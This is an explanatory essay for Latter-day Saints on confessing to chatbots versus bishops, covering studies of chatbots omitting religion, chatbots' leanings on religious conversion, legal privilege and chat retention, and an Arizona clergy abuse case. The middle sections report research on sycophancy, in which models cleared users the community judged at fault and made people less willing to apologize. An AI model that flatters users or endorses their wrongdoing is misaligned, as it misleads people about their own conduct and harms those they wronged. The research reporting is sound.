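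The gap partly reflects how the researchers chose the questions. They started with 343 and kept the 150 on which people and models differed most, so the gap across the full set must be smaller. They had also told the models that filtered the WildChat questions to keep only those for which a good answer would probably be incomplete without religion or spirituality. Of the final 150 questions, 26 came from Latter-day Saint materials and 15 from all the other faith groups combined.

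This selection may also explain a contradiction in the results. Wingate and colleagues conclude that models bring up religion more readily for abstract questions about death and meaning than for practical ones about grief and marriage. The published percentages show almost the reverse, with grief highest and existential questions lowest. If models often mention religion when someone asks about death, many such questions would show only a small gap and drop out of the final set. The abstract questions that remained would mostly be ones where the models did not mention religion.

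The survey also asked people to imagine questions coming up "in conversation between two ordinary people", not with an AI. Someone might expect a friend to mention God and still not want ChatGPT to. That would fit Pew's finding that most Americans want AI to play no role in advising people about their faith. And the average rating was close to "maybe", the middle of the scale, so these Americans were not demanding religious answers.

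### An answer about guilt

Wingate and colleagues reproduce one answer to a user who writes, "I think I made a lot of mistakes in the past year," and asks what to do. The score for human expectations was 63%, but only 4% of models' answers mentioned religion.

The answer the researchers print, from OpenAI's GPT-5.4, advises the user to write down their mistakes, work out which can still be fixed, and apologize to anyone they hurt. The apology should name what the user did, make no excuses and include what they will do differently. The researchers object that this leaves out confession, repentance, absolution and forgiveness, and that many people who ask such a question want moral restoration.

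They are right that the chatbot's answer leaves out God, but it covers much of what a bishop would want from a repentant member, including an honest account, an apology and a change of conduct. It does not excuse the user.

The answer also ends by suggesting that someone with overwhelming shame might talk to a "therapist, counselor, spiritual advisor, or trusted mentor". A spiritual advisor sounds like a religious leader, so the answer arguably deserved full credit under the researchers' rule, but they present it as an example of an answer with no religious content. If the judging model missed many mentions like this one, the true rate is higher than 8%.

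Wingate told Axios that AI systems encourage people to talk to parents, teachers, friends and therapists, but not to "a pastor, a rabbi, an imam, or a spiritual leader". The paper says they "rarely" suggest clergy, not that they never do, and bases the comparison on informal experiments. The main results don't count referrals to clergy separately. But any such referral should have counted as a mention of religion, so the systems can't have referred people to clergy often unless the judge missed many of those referrals.

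The bishop may be the most important omission for a Latter-day Saint. A member with a serious sin can turn to prayer and scripture without being told to, but the church requires her to talk to her bishop. A list of people to confide in that leaves him out could make it easier for her to put off that conversation.

### Is silence about religion a bias?

Wingate and colleagues call the pattern "omissive bias", a systematic failure to mention a relevant perspective. But every answer leaves out almost everything that could be said, so an omission needs some further reason to count as a bias.

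The obvious defense of the chatbots is that they have no information about who is asking. Advice to pray might offend a grieving atheist, and advice to see a priest would be of little use to a Muslim. DZ Kalman, who interviewed Wingate for the podcast, suggested that AI companies think it safer to leave religion out until users mention their own faith.

Wingate replied that a secular outlook is also a stance, and that leaving religion out has consequences when so many people use AI for advice. He doesn't want chatbots to preach, and would be happy with a closing sentence that mentions religious perspectives and offers to explore them. The church quotes Gong making a related argument, that portraying faiths accurately is "not an imposition of religion on AI" but "a public necessity". That is a good reason for a chatbot to describe a religion accurately when asked, but a weaker reason to bring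 up religion unprompted.

*Study Finds AI Often Omits Religious Perspectives in Ethical Questions* (2026), published by the Pagan news site The Wild Hunt, also objected that the survey measured what people expected to hear, not whether religious content makes advice better, and that everyone surveyed was American. It asked whether AI should be a source of ethical guidance at all. Wingate has some sympathy with that doubt. He told Kalman that he doesn't ask AI any life questions himself, although he called this "a bit of a luxury belief" for someone with a supportive family and religious community.

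Wingate's extra sentence seems a reasonable compromise, since it would barely inconvenience a nonreligious user. But "bias" suggests a slant that someone should have corrected, and it isn't clear that anyone at the companies has considered the matter. Wingate and colleagues found almost no mention of religion in either OpenAI's Model Spec or Claude's constitution, and they think the chatbots' silence about it may simply have emerged from training.

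These results have limited bearing on worthiness. The filters for the WildChat questions removed any that used openly religious language, but a member who asks about her "temple recommend" has already told the chatbot roughly what she believes. The study is more relevant to a member who writes only that she feels guilty.

### Do chatbots steer people between faiths?

Chatbots respond unevenly when users bring up religion. In *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user tell each of 20 models that they had belonged to one religion all their life, now felt drawn to another, and wanted the model's thoughts. The study used 14 religious identities, including Latter-day Saint, atheist and agnostic. That gave 182 possible moves from one identity to another (14 × 13), and 3,640 answers across all the models.

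GPT-5.4 scored each answer from 1 (strongly discourages the move) to 7 (strongly encourages it). Six people independently scored 28 of the answers, and their ratings agreed closely with GPT-5.4's. For each religion, the researchers subtracted the average score for leaving from the average score for joining. For example, a faith that averaged 4.5 for joining and 3.5 for leaving would score +1, making it a favored destination.

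Catholicism, the Bahá'í faith and Sikhism scored best, and Jehovah's Witnesses, atheism and agnosticism scored worst. Latter-day Saints were "somewhat disfavored", according to Religion News Service's *AI has a bias toward Catholicism, researchers say* (2026). These are averages across models whose results often differed. The religions involved explained about 30% of the variation in scores, and differences in how individual models treated particular religions explained another 21%. Grok 4.20 had the strongest preferences.

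BYU's news release called these patterns biases, but Israelsen and colleagues say that not every asymmetry is one, because religions differ in how much they demand and how readily they accept converts. When the simulated user wanted to leave Judaism for the Jehovah's Witnesses, Claude Sonnet 4.6 warned that former members report serious psychological distress from leaving, which may be useful information. Wingate, who did not co-write this paper, thinks a chatbot could fairly be either cautious or supportive about conversion, as long as it treats every conversion the same way.

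A member who has decided she will never be worthy might well ask a chatbot whether to leave the church. If its answers lean slightly toward leaving, they could affect her decision. The experiment didn't test that conversation, and its simulated users didn't mention guilt.

Most of the models also tended to encourage whatever move the user proposed, and only Anthropic's leaned toward discouraging it. Israelsen and colleagues suggest that the encouragement may reflect sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with users or approve of what they did, regardless of merit.

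### When the chatbot takes your side

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known study of this tendency in personal advice. It tested 11 models between March and August 2025. On ordinary requests for advice, the models endorsed the user's actions 47% more often than human advisers did.

The researchers then took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. In every post they chose, the forum had judged the writer to be at fault. The models cleared the writer in 51% of cases. The Decoder described a case in which someone had hung their trash on a tree in a park with no trash cans. The top human reply explained that the lack of cans meant visitors should take their trash home, while GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up.

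The 51% figure is about what random guessing would produce. Every writer in the set had been found at fault, so any mistake a model made favored the writer. The comparison with human advisers is better evidence that models are too lenient.

A third test used 6,560 statements about possibly harmful conduct, such as deceiving someone. The typical model explicitly approved or disapproved in only about a fifth of cases. Among those explicit answers, the models approved 47% of the time, so the typical model openly endorsed roughly one statement in ten. That figure leaves out answers that help with a bad plan without commenting on it, which a user could easily take as approval.

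Cheng and colleagues also ran two experiments on how approval affects people. In the more realistic one, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed some chatbots to treat the participant's behavior as justified and others as unjustified. People who talked to the approving chatbots rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were also about half a point less willing to apologize, make things better or change.

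This comparison probably exaggerates the harm, because the second chatbot's instructions described the participant's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some of the difference could come from people feeling chastened by that chatbot. The experiment can't separate this from the first chatbot's effect, but a third group who discussed their conflict with nobody would have helped.

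Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published a later version under the same title in *Science* in March. It reports three experiments with 2,405 participants in all, and puts the models' extra approval at 49%. Even one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made people less willing to take responsibility.

Developers have since replaced many of the models in that study. The more recent conversion experiment suggests that most models on the market in spring 2026 still leaned toward approval, though it tested changes of religion rather than wrongdoing.

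The way developers train chatbots may help perpetuate the problem. Participants in the live experiment rated the approving chatbot's answers 9% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to use it again. If a company trains its models on ratings like these, the models will tend to become more approving.

### Why approval matters to someone who may have done wrong

You can taste that a chatbot's recipe is bad, but if it wrongly tells you that you treated your sister well, you may never find out, particularly if you then stop talking to her. People are also poor at spotting the problem, as participants called the approving chatbot "objective" and "fair" about as often as they did the critical one.

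Members decide for themselves what to take to the bishop, so if a chatbot convinces a member that a sin wasn't serious, that member may not tell anyone with more experience about it.

Wingate, who also worries about this, told Kalman that religion involves friction because it sometimes requires people to repent and change, and that AI is not especially good at asking people to do hard things. An essay in Meridian Magazine's *The Church of the Chatbot*, written for Latter-day Saints, contrasts the bishop's office with an algorithm that offers "comforting words but no call to change".

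However, the GPT-5.4 answer about a year of mistakes did include a call to change, perhaps because its user had already admitted doing wrong and asked how to put it right. The people in the Reddit posts were still hoping to hear that they had done nothing wrong. A chatbot that goes along with its user's framing could be quite helpful to someone who has decided to repent, but bad for someone looking for an excuse.

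### Guilt that reassurance doesn't settle

Some people have the opposite problem and feel guilty about things that weren't wrong. Scrupulosity is a form of obsessive-compulsive disorder in which a person is tormented by the fear of having sinned. They might confess the same small lie repeatedly, or repeat a prayer because the first one didn't feel sincere. *New Era*'s advice to see the bishop if you feel guilty or unsettled would be hard on a teenager with this condition, who may feel that way most of the time.

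Reassurance relieves such a person, but the doubt soon comes back and they ask again. Therapists therefore usually try to help patients live with the uncertainty instead of answering the question each time. A chatbot that says "you did nothing wrong" might strengthen the compulsion even if it is correct.

A bishop or a husband would probably notice by the tenth time they heard the same question. A chatbot will keep answering, and if it has no memory of earlier conversations, it will treat the tenth request like the first. Making chatbots sterner would not help, since a scrupulous person would take criticism as confirmation of their fears. They need someone to notice the repetition and suggest a therapist, a referral that chatbots apparently make readily. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues don't show how such people fare, because they covered disputes with other people, not recurring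 guilt.

### What is different about LDSBot?

In 2023, Coates launched LDSBot, which answers from a database of Latter-day Saint material. By August 2025 it had 1,500 users a day, according to KUER (2025), a Utah public radio station. Sunday is its busiest day, and Coates said some people ask it questions in class at church while the teacher is speaking.

The B. H. Roberts Foundation says LDSBot is not affiliated with the church and "does not truly understand anything". The foundation's list of what the bot does well includes gospel conversation, doctrine, scripture, biblical languages, and outlining and writing talks, but not counseling people about their sins.

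A general chatbot has to work out whether religion is relevant and, if so, which one. LDSBot assumes the user wants a Latter-day Saint answer, so it should rarely leave religion out, but its users depend on what the foundation put in the database.

The database doesn't necessarily prevent sycophancy. Chatbots of this kind typically search their collection for relevant passages and give them to a general language model, which writes the reply. Even if the passages come from the General Handbook, the model could still have learned to side with the user.

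### One worthiness question, three systems

Suppose the thirty-year-old woman who slept with her boyfriend tells her story and asks whether she is worthy to attend her sister's temple wedding.

If she asks a general chatbot, the words "worthy" and "temple wedding" point to her religion. The model can draw on anything it learned about Latter-day Saints in training, which probably includes church publications, news stories and forums for former members. It may also be able to find the handbook online. But its developers built it to give helpful answers on every subject, not to put the handbook ahead of other sources.

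A chatbot may also get the church's rules wrong. CEFE-AI tested models on 1,300 questions about Latter-day Saint history and doctrine and found that accuracy did not rise steadily over time. A researcher in the group told Deseret News that new versions of Claude and Grok seem at first to have less knowledge of faith groups than the versions they replace.

If she leaves out the temple and asks only whether it was wrong to sleep with her boyfriend, the chatbot won't have the information that she made a covenant about it. The consortium's results suggest that its answer probably wouldn't mention religion or a bishop.

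LDSBot would take the covenant into account either way. Its design should lead it to material on the law of chastity, repentance and confession, which directs members in her position to the bishop. Because LDSBot is conversational, she could then argue that hers is a special case. How closely it kept to the handbook would depend partly on the underlying language model.

The church's own handbook assistant does something much narrower: it summarizes handbook passages. It should find her the rules on confession and temple recommends. But even a perfect summary would not settle whether she can go to the wedding, because her bishop and stake president decide that.

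The handbook assistant is the best place for her to start if she wants to know the rule. If she already knows it and is working out how to tell her bishop, either of the other two could help her more, as long as she asks for help with what to say and not for a judgment.

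## Who can read what a person confesses to a chatbot?

A confession to a bishop may leave no written record. The church's rules protect it, and so does clergy privilege, a legal rule that keeps some confidential communications with clergy out of court. A confession typed into a chatbot creates a written record, usually on a company's servers, and probably has neither protection.

Suppose a man in Utah has stolen $8,000 from his employer by padding his expenses. Theft is a serious sin, so he should tell his bishop. He could also type the same story into ChatGPT. Nobody at work has noticed yet, but his employer may sue him or call the police.

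### What happens to a confession the bishop hears

At first only the bishop knows. Under the handbook's chapter on *Repentance and Church Membership Councils* (2020), he may consult the stake president about holding a membership council. If they hold one in the ward, the bishop's counselors also hear the story. A stake council sometimes includes the high council, a larger group of local leaders. All of them owe the man the same confidentiality. If the man moves to another ward or the bishop's term ends before the matter is resolved, the bishop tells the man's new bishop. Otherwise, in a case like this one, the bishop generally needs the man's permission to tell anyone else.

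The bishop doesn't have to write anything down. If he keeps notes or sends emails, he must safeguard them and destroy them once he no longer needs them. He should also encourage the man to report the theft to the authorities and to get legal advice when reporting it.

All of this depends on the bishop following the rules. A bishop who gossips could do far more damage than a stranger at a technology company who reads the same words, because the whole ward knows the person who confessed. To someone who mainly fears the neighbors finding out, a chatbot may well feel more private.

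If the employer sues and wants the bishop to testify, Utah Rule of Evidence 503 lets the man refuse to disclose what he told the bishop and stop the bishop from disclosing it. The privilege applies only if he spoke privately to a cleric acting in a religious capacity, and if the communication was necessary for the cleric to do his job. Anyone the man reasonably believed was a cleric counts as one.

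Clergy privilege can also cover conversations that aren't formal confessions. In *Scott v. Hammock*, a woman sued her adoptive father for sexually abusing her and sought evidence of what he had told his bishop. The Utah Supreme Court ruled that the bishop did not have to disclose it. Most states protect any conversation in which someone seeks spiritual counsel from clergy, according to Church Law and Tax's *Confidential and Privileged Communications Between Members and Clergy* (1995).

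The privilege protects the conversation, but the employer can still use expense reports, bank records and colleagues' testimony as evidence of the theft. Telling a member of the clergy doesn't guarantee protection either. *Ruling* (Seely, August 2026) reported that an Arizona pastor could not keep a recording out of his criminal case. Another pastor had secretly recorded him admitting that he had sexually abused a girl.

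### When the confession is about child abuse

A bishop must promptly call the church's abuse help line about any possible abuse, so that its staff can advise him on how to help the victim and what the law requires. He should disclose a confidence before seeking advice only if he must do so to prevent life-threatening harm or serious injury and there is no time to ask.

Utah requires anyone who has reason to believe a child has been abused to report it. Child Welfare Information Gateway's *Clergy as Mandatory Reporters of Child Abuse and Neglect* (2023) describes an exemption for clergy who hear a confession directly from the abuser. The Utah Legislature's *H.B. 432*, passed in 2024, let clergy report ongoing abuse even if they learned of it in a confession, but did not change the clergy privilege in court. The text published by the Utah Attorney General covers the other cases.

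| How a Utah bishop learns of the abuse | What he must do under state law |
|---|---|
| The abuser confesses to him, and the abuse has ended | He need not report it |
| The abuser confesses to him, and he reasonably believes the abuse is continuing | He may report it but need not |
| The child, a relative or anyone else tells him | He must report it, even if the abuser has also confessed |

The most prominent dispute over these exemptions comes from Arizona. Around 2011, Paul Adams told his bishop, John Herrod, that he had sexually abused one of his children. He repeated the admission to Herrod with his own wife present, and later to a disciplinary council under the next bishop, Robert Mauzy, who excommunicated him. Neither bishop reported him. In 2017 the Department of Homeland Security found a video of the abuse online. Adams admitted to police that he had abused two of his daughters, and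 died in jail before trial.

Three of his children sued the church and the bishops. Arizona lets clergy withhold a confession if they determine that doing so is "reasonable and necessary within the concepts of the religion". In July 2025 an appeals court ruled that a jury could consider whether the bishops had broken the church's own rule about preventing serious injury. In *Doe v. The Corporation* (Lopez, 2026), the Arizona Supreme Court unanimously overturned that decision. The church had added the rule after these events, and the court held that the First Amendment generally bars judges and juries from deciding whether clergy followed their own doctrine. Courts can still step in if there was fraud or collusion for secular purposes.

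The church won the case, but the court said it was not deciding whether the bishops' silence was good policy. In November 2026 the children's lawyers asked the US Supreme Court to overturn the ruling (Fischer, 2026, *U.S. Supreme Court is asked to overturn Arizona church confessions ruling*).

The help line is also in dispute. Axios reported in 2025 that one of the bishops told police church officials had instructed him not to report Adams. *Church leaders not bound to report sexual abuse confessions* (André, 2026) describes a 2022 Associated Press investigation that found church lawyers had given bishops similar instructions. The church denied covering up abuse and argued that the investigation misrepresented its efforts. According to the church, its clergy asked Adams to report himself, encouraged his wife to report him, and learned the full extent of the abuse only in 2017. Lopez notes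 that Herrod asked Adams for permission to report the abuse.

Angela Walker, who directs a network of survivors of clergy abuse, told André that she feared predators would use a "confessional loophole". Tim Lennon of the Abuse Survivors Coalition called the decision "reckless, irresponsible, and harmful".

Randy Austin, an outside attorney for the church, argues that its abuse help line and clergy privilege both protect children. Walch (2025), in *Latter-day Saint abuse help line and clergy privilege protect children best*, quotes him as saying that abusers don't stop police officers to confess but sometimes go to bishops. He said the help line leads to hundreds of reports to authorities each year. In one case, help line staff stopped a bishop from confronting a scoutmaster whom a boy had accused and had the bishop call the police instead.

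Austin may be right that fewer abusers would confess to a bishop who had to report them. But a confession protects a child only if someone acts on it, and Adams's bishops knew for years. The hundreds of annual reports also don't show how many more reports bishops would make if every state required them to.

A later dispute shows that help line calls can leave a lasting record. Beau Oyler, a former bishop, claimed in a video that he had spoken only to attorneys and that nobody had asked whether the child was safe. The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints' *Getting It Right* replies that records from August 2013 show three calls, with both an attorney and a licensed social worker, and that a therapist had already reported the abuse. The statement did not name the abuser. Bishops are supposed to destroy their own notes when they no longer need them, but the church still had records of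 these calls more than 13 years later.

### What happens to a confession typed into ChatGPT

If the man types his story into ChatGPT, OpenAI stores it. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025, last updated that October), a chat he deletes disappears from his account immediately. OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days, unless it must keep the chat for legal or security reasons. He can also choose in his settings whether OpenAI uses his chats to improve its models. The post is mainly about a lawsuit and doesn't cover when OpenAI staff may read ordinary chats.

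In May 2025 a court suspended that deletion. The New York Times and other news organizations were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement (*In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig.*) and wanted evidence of what ChatGPT had written. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs it would otherwise delete, even if users had asked for deletion or privacy laws required it. OpenAI objected that the order was vastly overbroad. The order applied to the free version of ChatGPT and most paid consumer accounts, but not to the versions for large businesses and universities.

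So if the man typed his confession in June 2025 and deleted it that evening, OpenAI had to keep it. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), agreed by the two sides that fall, let OpenAI resume normal deletion from September 26. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved, except chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also agreed to keep future logs from accounts linked to a list of websites, most with news-like names. OpenAI said in October that only a small legal and security team could see the saved chats, and that it was not giving them to the Times or the court "at this time".

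In the criminal case *United States v. Heppner*, the judge relied on Anthropic's privacy policy of February 19, 2025, which the company has since archived. Under that policy, Anthropic collected what users typed and what its chatbot Claude replied, and used both for training. It could also disclose personal data to third parties, including government regulators, and could do so in connection with legal disputes even without a subpoena. What happens to a member's chat depends on the service, the settings, and the terms in force at the time, which companies often revise.

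Utah's duty to report child abuse applies to "any individual", which presumably doesn't include a chatbot. But an employee of the company that runs the chatbot might have to report abuse after reading an abuser's chat, and would have no clergy exemption.

### LDSBot's questions on a conference screen

People who run smaller chatbots can also read what users type. Josh Coates, whose foundation runs LDSBot, shared a few dozen examples of users' questions at the Salt Lake City conference in November 2025, Deseret News reported. One came from the person who wanted to serve a mission and hoped, but didn't know, that God was real. The newspaper's account doesn't suggest that Coates identified anyone.

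Thousands of members could have asked that question. But if the thirty-year-old woman asked LDSBot about her boyfriend, her bishop and her sister's temple wedding next month, a friend in the audience might recognize her from those details, even without her name. The handbook requires her bishop to keep what she tells him confidential, but it doesn't bind the staff of the independent B. H. Roberts Foundation.

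### How courts treat conversations with AI

Heppner was an executive charged with defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After learning he was under investigation, he used Claude to prepare reports outlining his possible defense. FBI agents searched his home and seized about 31 documents recording those conversations. He argued that attorney-client privilege protected the documents because he had made them in order to talk to his lawyers and had later shared them with the lawyers.

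Rakoff (2026) rejected that argument in February in *United States v. Heppner*. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between clients and lawyers made to get or give legal advice, and Claude is not a lawyer. Rakoff also ruled that the conversations weren't confidential, because Heppner had shared them with Anthropic under its privacy policy. He cited a January 2026 order in the OpenAI litigation, which held that users lack substantial privacy interests in chats that they voluntarily disclose to an AI company and that the company keeps in the normal course of business.

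Rakoff thought the third requirement was a closer call. Heppner's lawyers hadn't told him to use Claude. If they had, Claude might have counted as their agent, and the result could have been different.

Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) says Rakoff applied ordinary privilege rules, and that some commentators overstated the ruling when they took it to mean that using AI on a legal matter automatically forfeits privilege. AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* pairs the case with *Warner v. Gilbarco*, in which a court protected AI-assisted material prepared for litigation. Rakoff's decision doesn't bind Utah's state courts, and it concerned lawyers rather than clergy.

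The FBI found Heppner's chats at his home, not at Anthropic. A member who worries about privacy should probably think first about who else can open her phone or laptop.

### Why clergy privilege probably doesn't cover a chatbot

The man who stole from his employer would have trouble meeting Utah's conditions if he had confessed only to ChatGPT. A chatbot is not a minister or a "similar functionary of a religious organization", and he could hardly claim he thought it was. It holds no religious office, so his confession couldn't help it carry out the duties of one. A court might also decide, as Rakoff did, that he couldn't expect confidentiality from a company whose terms allowed it to share his words.

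In Arizona, even what a person confides to a fellow church member may not be privileged. Lopez defines a confession as an admission made to clergy for the purpose of absolution, and cites an earlier case in which a woman lost her claim to the privilege because she hadn't shown that the church member she confessed to was a clergyman.

The same opinion gives churches very wide freedom to decide who their clergy are, so a church that ordained a chatbot could argue that judges have no right to question its decision. But Arizona's law refers to a clergy member as a "person", and Latter-day Saint leaders have said that AI has no divine authority. Neither ChatGPT nor the church's own handbook assistant is therefore a member of the clergy.

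If a man uses ChatGPT to work out what he will tell his bishop, his later conversation with the bishop is privileged, but Rakoff's reasoning suggests that the chat is not. Heppner couldn't make his chats privileged by giving them to his lawyers afterwards. Rakoff also ruled that Heppner gave up any privilege over information from his lawyers when he typed it into Claude, so pasting the bishop's advice into ChatGPT could give up privilege too.

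The man would have one argument that Heppner lacked. Utah allows disclosure to "other persons in furtherance of the purpose of the communication", and he could say that preparing a confession furthers its purpose. To accept this, a court would have to treat ChatGPT or OpenAI as such a person, which seems doubtful.

### Should there be an AI privilege?

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to the 2025 preservation order by suggesting that talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or doctor, and that society might need an "AI privilege". The church says bishops keep confessions confidential because members may not confess or ask for guidance if they think the bishop will repeat what they say. People may also hold back from confiding in a chatbot if they think a court could read the conversation.

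Ira Robbins, whom Rakoff quotes, argues against a privilege for conversations with chatbots. Recognized privileges require "a trusting human relationship", such as one with a licensed professional who owes the client duties and can be disciplined for breaking them. A bishop has no license, but he owes a duty to his church and to the person confessing, and a chatbot has no comparable duty. Some commentators answer that a chatbot is more like a word processor than a confidant, so typing into it shouldn't count as telling anyone. Rakoff replied that using a word processor doesn't make a document privileged either.

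Privileges also keep relevant evidence out of court. An AI privilege could protect a member who wants to talk about an affair, but it could also protect a fraudster's plans or an abuser's account of what he did. Legislators could make exceptions, as Utah and Arizona have done for clergy, but they would then face the same arguments about what the exceptions should cover.

A legal privilege also wouldn't necessarily stop a company from reading chats, training models on them or losing them to hackers. Deleting chats sooner would help more with those problems and leave less for a court to demand. But users would still have to rely on the company to delete them, and a judge could order it to keep them.
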